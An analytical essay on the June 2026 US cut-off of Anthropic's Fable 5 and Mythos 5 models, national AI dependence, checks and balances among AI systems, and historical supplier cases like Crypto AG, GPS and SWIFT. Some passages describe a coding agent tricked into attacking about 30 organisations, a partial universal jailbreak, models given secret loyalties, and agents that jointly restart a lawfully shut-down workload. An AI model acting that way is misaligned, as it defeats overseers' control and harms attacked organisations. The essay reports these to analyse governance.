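The Amazon report was not the only reason for concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had judged too risky for general release. Anthropic also disclosed at the launch that Britain's AI Security Institute had, in a short test, made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how Chinese state-sponsored spies had already misused an Anthropic product in 2025, when they tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations by telling it that it was testing their defences.

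Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique exposed nothing dangerous. It said it had tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. If so, foreign hackers could still get from other models what the order stopped them from getting through that technique. This answers the Amazon report well, but it is a weaker answer to the fear that somebody would soon find a broader jailbreak. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

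James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that the United States overestimated its lead because at least four other countries have roughly similar hacking capabilities. He may be right about those countries' human hackers and existing tools, but in hacking tests that July the best closed American models were well ahead of the leading Chinese open model. That lead did not last, since by October Moonshot had released a model that roughly matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

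Keeping Mythos 5 from foreigners could therefore have given defenders about four more months, which would help only if they used the time to repair their systems. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that Washington was neglecting such repairs, and notes that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from its civilian cybersecurity agency. It also warns that limiting access concentrates control of AI in a few companies and government agencies.

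Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, mentions two other possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, and a report that the company had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. He thinks the decisive reason may never be known. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. That seems right, since the order also cut off Americans and ended within three weeks, though European users still lost access to the models.

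### Who lost access, and what kept working

Companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had built the models into their operations and had to stop in the middle of tasks.

All of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working, as did its competitors' models. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so most users could go back to whatever they had used the week before. The episode showed how quickly a government can cut off a rented model, but it was a mild test of the effects, which would be far more serious if a country lost every American model for a year.

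America's allies received no special treatment. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). When the US government began to restore access, it started with American institutions, which could use Mythos 5 to search their own systems for weaknesses while their counterparts in allied countries waited.

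Renting from a second American company would have been only a partial safeguard. On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request, without an export order. In the terms of the earlier hitting-set example, a country that rents from both companies is still exposed to one government.

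Rozenshtein thinks the administration also wanted a quick settlement, partly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. At the G7 summit, President Macron of France argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. Foreign customers may therefore have some collective influence over the United States, even though no single customer could have stopped the order. But they have no lasting assurance of access. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

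### What governments promised

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states respond to a dominant power by building up their own strength or allying against it. In June, European leaders promised to build up their own AI, but they also asked for closer cooperation with the United States.

The G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that one purpose was to strengthen the partners' defences against rivals such as China. Such a scheme would make its members safer from hackers but more dependent on American goodwill. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest.

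Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist" and said that France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down, according to Newsday (2026). The Commission's head of technology policy, Henna Virkkunen, said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, as China Daily (2026) reports. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes similar calls from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a French centrist, and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right.

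These were mostly promises, and some of the plans behind them predated the cut-off. The Commission had presented a package to support European AI and cloud companies earlier that month, and the cut-off gave the package's supporters a new argument.

### What buyers did

Several developers tried to attract worried customers. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents all three as responses to the American order. The marketing was plausibly a response, but training a large model takes more than a day, so work on the models must have begun earlier.

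Usage figures are more informative, and they show that customers were turning to Chinese models well before June. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives businesses access to many companies' models. Park's *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* cites a CNBC investigation of American companies on the platform. Chinese models had handled at least 30% of these companies' traffic every week since early February, peaking at 46%, compared with an average of 11% over the previous twelve months. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the four most-used models on the whole platform were already Chinese when the order came.

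The shift continued, and by mid-July the Chinese share among American companies had reached a record 58%, according to an August article in Fortune (2026). The cut-off may have contributed, but Chinese models also cost 60–90% less than American ones. OpenRouter's customers are also not typical, since many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Data from the payments company Ramp, reported in another August article in Fortune (2026), suggest a smaller change. Among businesses that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July.

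Many customers also came back. The investor Tunguz estimates that Fable 5 earned about 75% as much in July as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most expensive mainline model. Companies seem to have been willing to rely on a model that the US government had just withdrawn, presumably because it was good and they could switch if it became unavailable again.

There is little evidence that governments have switched suppliers. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir with a French one, and that its German counterpart had also changed suppliers. But those contracts were for data-processing software, and nothing connects either decision to the Anthropic order. A government can take years to replace a supplier, so the lack of quick changes does not show that the promises were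 empty.

### A layered defence

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that small and middle powers cannot afford to train frontier models and should instead prepare several defences against losing access to them. Some of these defences would protect a country's independence better than others.

**Access guarantees** are standing agreements with a producer state. They would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy for those who lose access. They are the only part of the strategy that would preserve use of the frontier models themselves. Countries with something the producer state needs are best placed to negotiate. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips.

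But a government can break its promise in an emergency, and a contract with a company doesn't help if the law forbids the company to deliver. America's allies have doubted such assurances before, over satellite navigation. The agreement may also require political concessions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. A country that secures its access this way may be better defended against hackers but less willing to oppose its supplier.

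A country can also run models in data centres it controls. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that doing this for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for a frontier training programme. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A machine that size can run models for ministries but could not keep pace with the leaders in training them. It would have kept a downloaded model running throughout June, though its chips come from abroad and will eventually need replacing.

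Those data centres need a model that no supplier can withdraw, so the strategy includes a locally stored copy of an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend at least two other suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and regular tests of switching to the fallback. Running a stored model is harder than storing it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its Kimi K3, so a ministry that has the file but not the hardware has no working reserve.

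In mid-June the best such reserve was probably GLM-5.2, which was about six months behind the leading closed models. A model that far behind can still sort security alerts, review code and decide which repairs are most urgent, but it can't keep up with an attacker using a frontier model.

Open models are also becoming a political target. In July the American government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones. An association representing 179 founders and companies objected, and two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint defence of open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure that outsiders could not inspect. American restrictions could not erase a copy on a foreign government's own machines, but they might stop American cloud companies from hosting the model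 or pressure allies to abandon it. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights instead of relying on a website for them.

The fallback has another weakness for states hoping to protect one another. If dozens of governments store the same leading open model, a cut-off would push them all onto it at once. Their AI systems would keep working, but would be more likely to all miss the same forgery or attack than when the governments rented different models. States could reduce this risk by choosing different fallbacks, even if some are slightly weaker.

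**Pooled regional capacity** lets countries share computing power that none could afford alone. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, compared with about 550,000 in the American company SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. A shared European centre could run large open models for many governments and train better models than most members could separately. It would still use imported chips, and its members would have to agree in advance who gets priority in a crisis.

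Even together, these measures would leave a country with less capable AI after a cut-off, but they are meant to make the decline gradual enough to manage. Woodward and Rogoyski add that for a country with little money, ordinary security work such as installing updates and protecting passwords almost certainly protects more today than training a model, because AI-assisted attacks still mostly exploit basic weaknesses.

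### China's draft controls

A plan to rent from both producer states assumes that they will not restrict access at the same time. China also has the means to restrict access. In August, Compliance Week predicted that Beijing could control who receives a finished model by adding little to its existing rules on releasing AI.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable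 and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

The Chinese draft would restrict the transfer of models to foreign countries. A government needs such a transfer if it wants to run a model itself. The draft would leave alone the use of models that stay on companies' servers, which is the kind of use the American order restricted. A commission like Saudi Arabia's, in which MiniMax delivered a finished model to HUMAIN, might in future require a licence if the model used a listed technology.

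Under the proposed rules, governments could keep using Chinese open models they have already downloaded, but their access to updates is less certain. Beijing would still have to grant a simplified licence, and it could become slower to do so if, for instance, hackers used a Chinese open model against Chinese targets. The draft already affects companies, which must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list comes into force, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

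## Separate AI systems within one state

Rival AI systems abroad do little to protect citizens from their own government. Foreign governments have no role in another country's courts or budget, and many will tolerate repression by a useful partner, so a check on the government has to come from inside the country.

James Madison, one of the drafters of the American constitution, made the classic argument for such a check in *The Federalist 51* (Madison, 1788). He argued that written limits on power were not enough, so the parts of a government had to be arranged to keep one another in place. Each part needs "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. They should not depend on the others for their pay either, or their independence will exist only in name. Because "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", they also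 need both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others.

Most of this carries over to AI. Deciding which model an institution uses and who trains and updates it is the equivalent of appointment, and the budget for computing power is the equivalent of pay. A parliament whose AI ran on the interior ministry's servers could hardly use it to investigate that ministry. The motive is harder to reproduce. A judge who gives way to the president loses some of her own office's power. An AI model holds no office and does roughly what its training and instructions lead it to do, so the people who run it have to supply the ambition.

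### Power without cooperation

Madison could assume that a would-be tyrant needs other people to carry out his orders. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse, desert or leak the plan. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could do these people's work, which would let a small group seize power with very little help.

The paper describes three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone with access to a model's training, perhaps at the company that makes it, could give it a secret loyalty that emerges only after the armed forces have adopted it. Or a few people could get exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

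Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 military units, and each has a 2% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 obey is only 13%. If copies of one AI model control all the units and respond identically, that chance rises to 98%. Identical responses could also protect citizens if the model reliably refused illegal orders, because every unit would then refuse. The outcome would depend on how that one model was trained and who could change it.

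Separate AI systems would help most against exclusive access, since a court or legislature with comparable AI could understand what the executive was doing. They would also help expose a secret loyalty, provided the testing institution used a model from a different developer. They would do much less against a president who had already replaced his soldiers, because even if a court correctly ruled an order illegal, there might be nobody left to disobey it.

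### What happens when rulers divide armed force

Nobody has yet observed rival AI systems restraining each other inside a state, but rulers have long set armed forces against one another. They create presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's chain of command, a practice called counterbalancing. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied whether it prevents coups, using more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to describe the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). Many earlier studies had looked mainly at rulers who survived, which made it hard to tell whether counterbalancing was why they survived.

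De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with rival forces. But these rulers do not face fewer attempts, and creating a new rival force is associated with a higher risk of an attempt in the following year, because soldiers resent losing money and status to a competitor.

Whether a ruler gains overall depends on the size of the two effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and that half of attempts succeed, which is close to the historical rate. His annual risk of being overthrown is then 2%. If a new guard cuts the success rate to 30%, he is safer only if the annual chance of an attempt stays below about 6.7%.

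Sixteen case studies, four of them of successful coups, suggest that counterbalancing works, when it does, because members of the rival force expect a new regime to demote or disband them, so they resist. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that this explanation fitted the cases much better than another possibility, that plotters find it hard to coordinate because the commanders of separate forces rarely meet. The better explanation is close to Madison's argument about personal motives. It also weakens the hope that AI could take over the work of a rival force, because an AI system that replaced the guards would not have their reason to fight.

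The type of force seems to matter too. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. An elite guard may still help defeat a coup once it begins. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, found that in coups from 1950 to 2017, plotters were more likely to succeed if they captured the leader, and less likely to capture a leader who had already created a guard.

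There are good reasons to be cautious about this evidence. De Bruin acknowledges that rulers may create new forces because they already expect a coup, in which case the forces would not be causing the extra attempts. Results also depend on what researchers count. According to *Coup proofing*, Powell (2012) found that the number of ground combat organisations made no significant difference to coups, but that paramilitary forces reduced both coup attempts and successful coups. Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book, said his own research had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

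Rival forces can also make a failed coup much bloodier. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight makes it more likely. She contrasts a bloodless 1963 coup in the Dominican Republic with one in 1965 that turned into a civil war. A country that gave its army and police separate AI-controlled weapons would run a similar risk, and the fighting could spread faster than politicians could negotiate.

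A more basic problem is that counterbalancing is meant to protect a ruler from the army, while Madison's aim was to protect citizens from their rulers. De Bruin's book covers traditional military coups and leaves out self-coups, in which an elected leader seizes powers that the constitution gives to others. *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* gives the example of Tunisia, where President Kais Saied froze parliament in July 2021, dismissed the prime minister and then rewrote the constitution. A presidential guard would not have hindered Saied and might have helped him. De Bruin's evidence therefore supports the general idea that people resist a seizure of power when they would lose from it, but it doesn't show that separate forces restrain the person who commands them all.

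### AI for courts, legislatures and auditors

Courts, legislatures and auditors are better placed to restrain a ruler, because he does not command them. They have no weapons, so giving them AI is also less likely to provoke the army. An audit office could use it to check every government payment instead of a sample. A legislature could work through thousands of pages of regulations before a vote, or test a model that the army wanted to buy. Madison called the division between national and state governments a "double security", and regional governments in a federal country could also use AI in these ways. The Swiss canton of Ticino already runs its own translation model.

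These institutions may need AI just to keep doing their current jobs, because a court that reviews a few hundred decisions a year can't supervise an AI system that makes millions. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that government agencies increasingly use AI to write, interpret and carry out policy, while the legal rules on delegating decisions, giving reasons and judicial review still assume a human official.

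Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues go further and propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses. They argue that some systems already shape what people know, which choices they have and who gets resources, much as institutions do, though they do not mean that AI is a person. They trace five kinds of power among the four actors (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) and want each actor to be able to check the others. They limit their proposals to liberal democracies with market economies, because checks and balances need a government that can share power.

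The framework is useful for tracing how power moves between governments and companies, but less useful for conflicts inside a government, because the president and the supreme court both belong to "the state" and their AI systems both belong to "AI". If the two systems gave opposite advice about an emergency decree, the important facts would be who had instructed each system and who could switch it off. The framework also does not cover authoritarian countries, where citizens most need protection.

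Sahoo and Shenk address shutdown more directly. They imagine that a civilian government has lawfully ordered the shutdown of a dangerous AI workload, a program running on a large computing system. Five AI agents help run that system, with separate duties such as scheduling, cyber defence and managing identities. Sahoo and Shenk ask which combinations of agents could restart the workload even though each agent only does what its own rules allow.

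No agent can defeat the order alone from the normal starting state. But the five agents can form 31 groups, counting single agents, and 10 of those groups can defeat it. These are the groups that contain either one particular pair or one particular trio. The same pattern holds for the model's four emergency powers, each of which a different office approves. No single power causes a failure, but 7 of the 16 possible packages of powers do. Each office could therefore examine its own request carefully, find nothing wrong and still contribute to the loss of control.

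This is a hand-worked analysis of one invented system, so it can't show how often such failures would happen. It does identify a weakness in the obvious way to divide oversight, having each institution review its own AI. Somebody has to review all the systems together. Sahoo and Shenk also find that noticing the problem is not enough. Civilians in their model can see that the workload has restarted and stop it again, but the agents then restart it. A lasting stop has to cover copies and successors of the workload and stay in force when other parts of the system fail, so it will sometimes block a legitimate restart.

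Under a strict test for independence, a civilian authority needs a route to the off switch that the operators cannot alter, suppress, impersonate or revoke. The test covers everything the route relies on, including its power supply, staff and login system. A court with its own excellent model would fail if its orders reached the data centre through accounts that the defence ministry could cancel.

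### Who supplies the branches of government

Legally separate institutions often buy from the same companies. In August 2025, Anthropic offered its models to all three branches of the American government for $1. In Britain, the American company Palantir supplies data software to both the health service and the armed forces. China's army and police both use DeepSeek's models. Russia's military developers adapt open models from several countries and have no outside supplier who could object to their work.

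Government bodies can sometimes share a supplier without a problem. A health ministry and a defence ministry answer to the same cabinet, so they were never meant to restrain each other, and a common system may save money. Sharing matters much more when an auditor uses the same model as the ministry it audits, because both systems would tend to overlook the same errors and any secret loyalty in the base model would be present in both.

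The June 2026 cut-off exposed another difficulty with renting. The order came from the Commerce Department, so any congressional office or court that had started using Fable 5 would have lost it because of a decision by the executive branch. Nothing suggests that the commerce secretary meant to weaken Congress or the courts. But a president in a constitutional dispute could have a strong reason to restrict the other side's AI, and a judge might not rule in time to stop him.

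As in the earlier hitting-set example, buying from a second American company would not remove this risk. A legislature would be safer running an open-weight model on machines it owns and pays for from its own budget. The model would lag behind the best closed ones, but that would matter little for checking spending or reading regulations.

### Can a company refuse?

Companies can also restrain a government by refusing to let it use their AI in certain ways. The clearest test so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the American defence department. The department wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but in February 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

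Anthropic did not back down, and it suffered for it. By June, as Axios noted, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company as too dangerous for the government's own use, while the Commerce Department was treating its newest models as too dangerous for foreigners. A government can consistently distrust a supplier and still fear what its product could do in other hands, but the two positions together show how many ways a government can put pressure on a company under its jurisdiction. Madison's warning about pay applies here, because a company that relies on government contracts and licences is poorly placed to resist the officials who grant them.

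The refusal kept one company's models out of uses it objected to, but it probably did much less to keep the government from those uses, because the defence department had models from other leading companies on its own AI platform. Having many suppliers weakens this kind of check, since one company that agrees can be enough to defeat the others' refusal. If four companies could each do the job and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. Open weights make refusal harder still, as Meta found when Chinese military researchers used Llama 2. Having many systems is more useful for exposing a forgery, because one that raises the alarm can be enough.

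A refusal can still be of some use if it warns people. Citizens and legislators learned from the dispute that their government would not accept a contract ruling out mass surveillance, and they could respond by changing the law. An official who objected in private might have achieved less.

The main objection to relying on companies is that nobody elected them. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but not a chief executive who decides what the army may do. Madison considered a similar way to protect minorities, through an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. He thought it "a precarious security", because such an authority might side with the majority's injustice or turn against everyone. An AI company that refuses an abusive order could likewise help to carry one out later, under new owners.

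This objection is much stronger against some forms of refusal than others. A company that declines a contract in advance leaves an elected government free to buy elsewhere or build its own system, but a company that can disable weapons during a war has real power over that government, whatever its intentions. Madison doubted that even an elected president should have an absolute veto over the legislature, since he might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. A supplier's power to disable a system has the same defect, and voters cannot remove the supplier.

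Legislators could make the limits depend less on companies' consciences by writing them into law and giving a court the power to enforce them. A ban on mass surveillance would then apply to every supplier, including those willing to help with it, and to models the government had trained itself. But the court would need to find out how the government was using its AI and have a working way to shut it off.

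## Historical cases: when states shared a technology and when they built their own

Many states relied on a few suppliers for other technologies before AI. Governments have bought cipher machines, nuclear reactors and security software from abroad, navigated by another country's satellites, and sent payment orders through a shared network. Some later built their own versions. These cases provide evidence about how suppliers use their control, how long it takes states to escape dependence, and whether the new systems restrained anyone.

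### Crypto AG

For decades, governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, to keep their diplomatic and military messages secret. TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* reports that the company supplied some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. They rigged its machines so they could easily read the customers' messages.

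The rigging was hard to notice because the machines still scrambled and unscrambled messages correctly. A buyer who tested only that would have found nothing wrong. The Washington Post, which revealed the operation with German and Swiss broadcasters in February 2020, reported that the machines' apparently random patterns repeated often enough for American codebreakers to work them out. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines.

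Some customers became suspicious but kept buying. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines were compromised, but a company representative persuaded it that only an older device was weak. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, held him for nine months, and resumed its purchases soon after releasing him. Neither government had proof, and replacing the machines in every embassy would have been expensive. A second supplier might not have helped, since the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported in November 2020 that Omnisec, a rival Swiss company, had also sold manipulated devices.

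The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG and relied on their own ciphers. This protected their messages, but American spies still learned a good deal about both countries by reading the messages of governments that dealt with them. A state with an independent system can still lose secrets through partners that lack one.

Swiss neutrality did not protect Crypto AG's customers. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) summarises a parliamentary inquiry, which found that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since 1993 who owned the company. The service used that knowledge to decrypt foreign communications and did not tell the responsible minister. The inquiry's own report (Swiss Parliament, 2021) adds that one head of the service did not inform his successor, and that the service later played down the affair. The inquiry committee held the Swiss government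 partly responsible because the company had exported "vulnerable" machines for years, according to Space War's *Swiss spies benefitted from secret CIA encryption firm*.

The BND left the operation in the early 1990s, and the CIA ran it alone until 2018, when the company went into liquidation, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*. Most buyers never discovered the deception, though they had 48 years to do so.

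### Light-water reactors

Buyers of nuclear reactors, by contrast, knew who supplied them. Most power reactors use ordinary, or "light", water to cool the core and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Ordinary water also absorbs some neutrons, so these reactors need enriched uranium, and for years the United States was almost the only Western country selling it. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water can run on natural uranium, which is one reason Britain, France and Canada began with those designs.

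Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years, according to Nuclear Engineering International, which draws on a 1990 study of technological lock-in by the economist Robin Cowan. The magazine attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to factors outside the technology. The US Navy had chosen them for its submarines and paid for much of their development, so they had a long head start when electricity companies began to order reactors. Each new plant then gave its builders more experience with the design. Cowan concluded that light water became entrenched even though many experts considered other designs better.

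Suppose the first plant of design A costs 100, the first plant of design B costs 90, and the cost of either falls by 10% whenever the number built doubles. If a navy has paid for the first 15 plants of design A, the sixteenth costs about 66. A utility choosing for itself will buy A at 66 rather than B at 90, even though the sixteenth plant of design B would have cost only 59. That purchase makes A cheaper still for the next buyer.

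France and Britain tried for 15 years to make their gas-graphite reactor design the basis of nuclear power worldwide. Their last foreign sale of one of these reactors was to Spain in 1967. By the end of 1975, Canada's heavy-water CANDU was the only remaining competitor to light-water reactors, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. France had by then switched to an American light-water design. Britain kept using gas cooling, at great cost. Construction of its Dungeness B power station began in 1965, and the station first produced electricity in 1983.

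India depended on the United States for reactor fuel and on Canada for engineering help. Its two American light-water reactors at Tarapur, which opened in 1969, needed American enriched uranium. After India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, the United States tightened its export law and stopped the deliveries, and India had to turn to France for fuel. Canada also ended its help with two heavy-water reactors in Rajasthan, the first of which was already running. Indian engineers used the knowledge they already had to finish the second in 1981, roughly eight years after the first, and developed the design into a long series of Indian reactors.

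France later suffered from a flaw shared among its reactors. In late 2021 the state electricity company, EDF, found cracks in the safety pipework of one reactor and then shut others of similar design for inspection. At one point in 2022, the problem kept a dozen of its 56 reactors out of service. The cracks and delayed maintenance together cut France's nuclear output that year by more than a fifth, to its lowest level since 1988.

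EDF linked the cracks mainly to the pipe layout in its newer designs, and its oldest reactors were much less affected. The weakness was therefore not common to all light-water reactors, and two countries could both use light water without sharing it. Standard designs also helped with repairs, because EDF could develop one method and use it at many plants.

### CrowdStrike and the software monoculture

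On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Falcon checks for signs of an attack and runs deep inside the operating system, so a serious error in it can crash the whole computer. The update made Falcon try to read a twenty-first item of data when it had received only 20. This crashed Windows, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

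CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not help machines that could no longer start. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and the company needed about ten days to get nearly all of them back online. Airlines grounded flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion.

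Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. A regulator counting machines would not have considered Falcon a monoculture. But its main customers included large organisations that run essential services, so the failures were concentrated where they did the most harm. The buyers knew they used CrowdStrike, but many probably did not know that this type of update would reach all their machines at once, even if they had chosen to delay new versions of the software itself.

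In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six other security experts, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, argued that when almost everyone uses the same software, as they did with Windows, one flaw can bring down a large part of the world's computers. One of their remedies was a rule that no operating system should run more than half of the machines in a critical industry or a government. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @stake after the report came out, and three years later he felt "total vindication", according to eWeek (2006).

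Critics answered that attackers go wherever the users are. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, an analyst named Gartenberg pointed out that Macintosh users regularly suffered from viruses when Apple's market share was larger. He predicted that any alternative to Windows would attract attacks as it grew. He may have been right, but two systems with half the market each would be safer than one with all of it, unless the same attack worked on both. The objection also doesn't apply to the July 2024 outage, which wasn't caused by an attack.

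Alternatives already existed when the update went out. It did not affect Macs or machines running Linux, and China, where most organisations buy security software from domestic companies, had little disruption. China had replaced foreign software mainly because it feared spying and sanctions, but doing so also protected it from this accident, which it had not foreseen.

### Satellite navigation

The American armed forces built GPS and still run it. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver calculates its own location from the delays in signals from at least four satellites. Anyone can receive the signals without registering, so the United States cannot use GPS to see who depends on it. But it can degrade the signals, and until May 2000 it deliberately limited civilian accuracy to about 100 metres and reserved the precise service for its own forces and selected allies.

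Other powers knew this, and three of them paid for an alternative. The Soviet Union began GLONASS, its own system, during the Cold War. Russia completed it in 1995, but keeping it running required continual spending on replacement satellites. Russia could not afford this, and by 2001 only about seven of the 24 satellites still worked. The government then revived the programme and had a full set again in 2011.

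The European Union decided in 2002 to develop Galileo, despite objections from the Pentagon. Galileo began providing services in December 2016, by which time it had cost around €10 billion. China began work on BeiDou in 1994. Retired Chinese officers have claimed that GPS caused their forces to lose track of missiles during the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis, but nobody has confirmed this. China also invested in Galileo for a while, but was disappointed by how little influence it gained. BeiDou covered the Asia-Pacific region by the end of 2012 and the whole world in 2020.

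The new systems have made navigation much more reliable. In July 2019 a fault in Galileo's ground equipment interrupted its services for about a week. Most people never noticed, because their phones also used GPS. Modern receivers combine signals from several constellations, and a country that has launched no satellites benefits as much as one that has.

But a single jammer can still block several constellations at once, because their signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground and are broadcast on the same or neighbouring frequencies. The frequencies are close so that cheap receivers can use all of these constellations, and this compatibility makes the systems good substitutes for each other.

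Even with Galileo, the United States kept some influence over Europe's satellite navigation. In 2004 the EU agreed to change Galileo's signals so that American forces could jam them in a war zone without disrupting their own military signal. The United States can no longer switch off the service Europe relies on, but its NATO allies accepted that it might block Galileo locally. Russia and China, which were not American partners, had no reason to offer a similar compromise.

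A regional system can exclude a country that helped build it, as Britain found with Galileo. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the remaining members barred it from the most secure parts of the programme. The British government considered building its own satellite constellation, at a cost of £3–5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020.

It is unclear whether the competition restrained the United States. President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in GPS signals in 2000, when Galileo was only a plan, partly to encourage worldwide use of the system. In 2007 the American government announced that its next generation of satellites would be unable to introduce such errors. Rival systems gave it a commercial reason to make that promise, because users who distrusted GPS would soon be able to switch.

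### Bank messaging

SWIFT is the network through which banks send one another payment instructions. In the 1970s, the First National City Bank of New York was promoting its own messaging system. European banks and the bank's American competitors feared having to rely on it, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016, SWIFT connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries (Farrell and Newman 2019, *Weaponised interdependence*).

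SWIFT became an instrument of power because nearly all major banks came to depend on it. Nobody had designed it for that purpose, but each bank that joined made it more useful to the others. Farrell and Newman call such a point in a network a hub. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch everyone. It can also exclude others from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

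The United States has used SWIFT both to gather financial information and to cut off Iranian banks. SWIFT refused a request for its records from an international anti-money-laundering body in 1992. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded them by subpoena. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, which made refusal much harder, and for years it secretly supplied information on terrorist finance. In 2012, American and European sanctions forced it to disconnect Iranian banks. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the EU opposed a second exclusion, but SWIFT cut off key Iranian institutions again under the threat of American sanctions.

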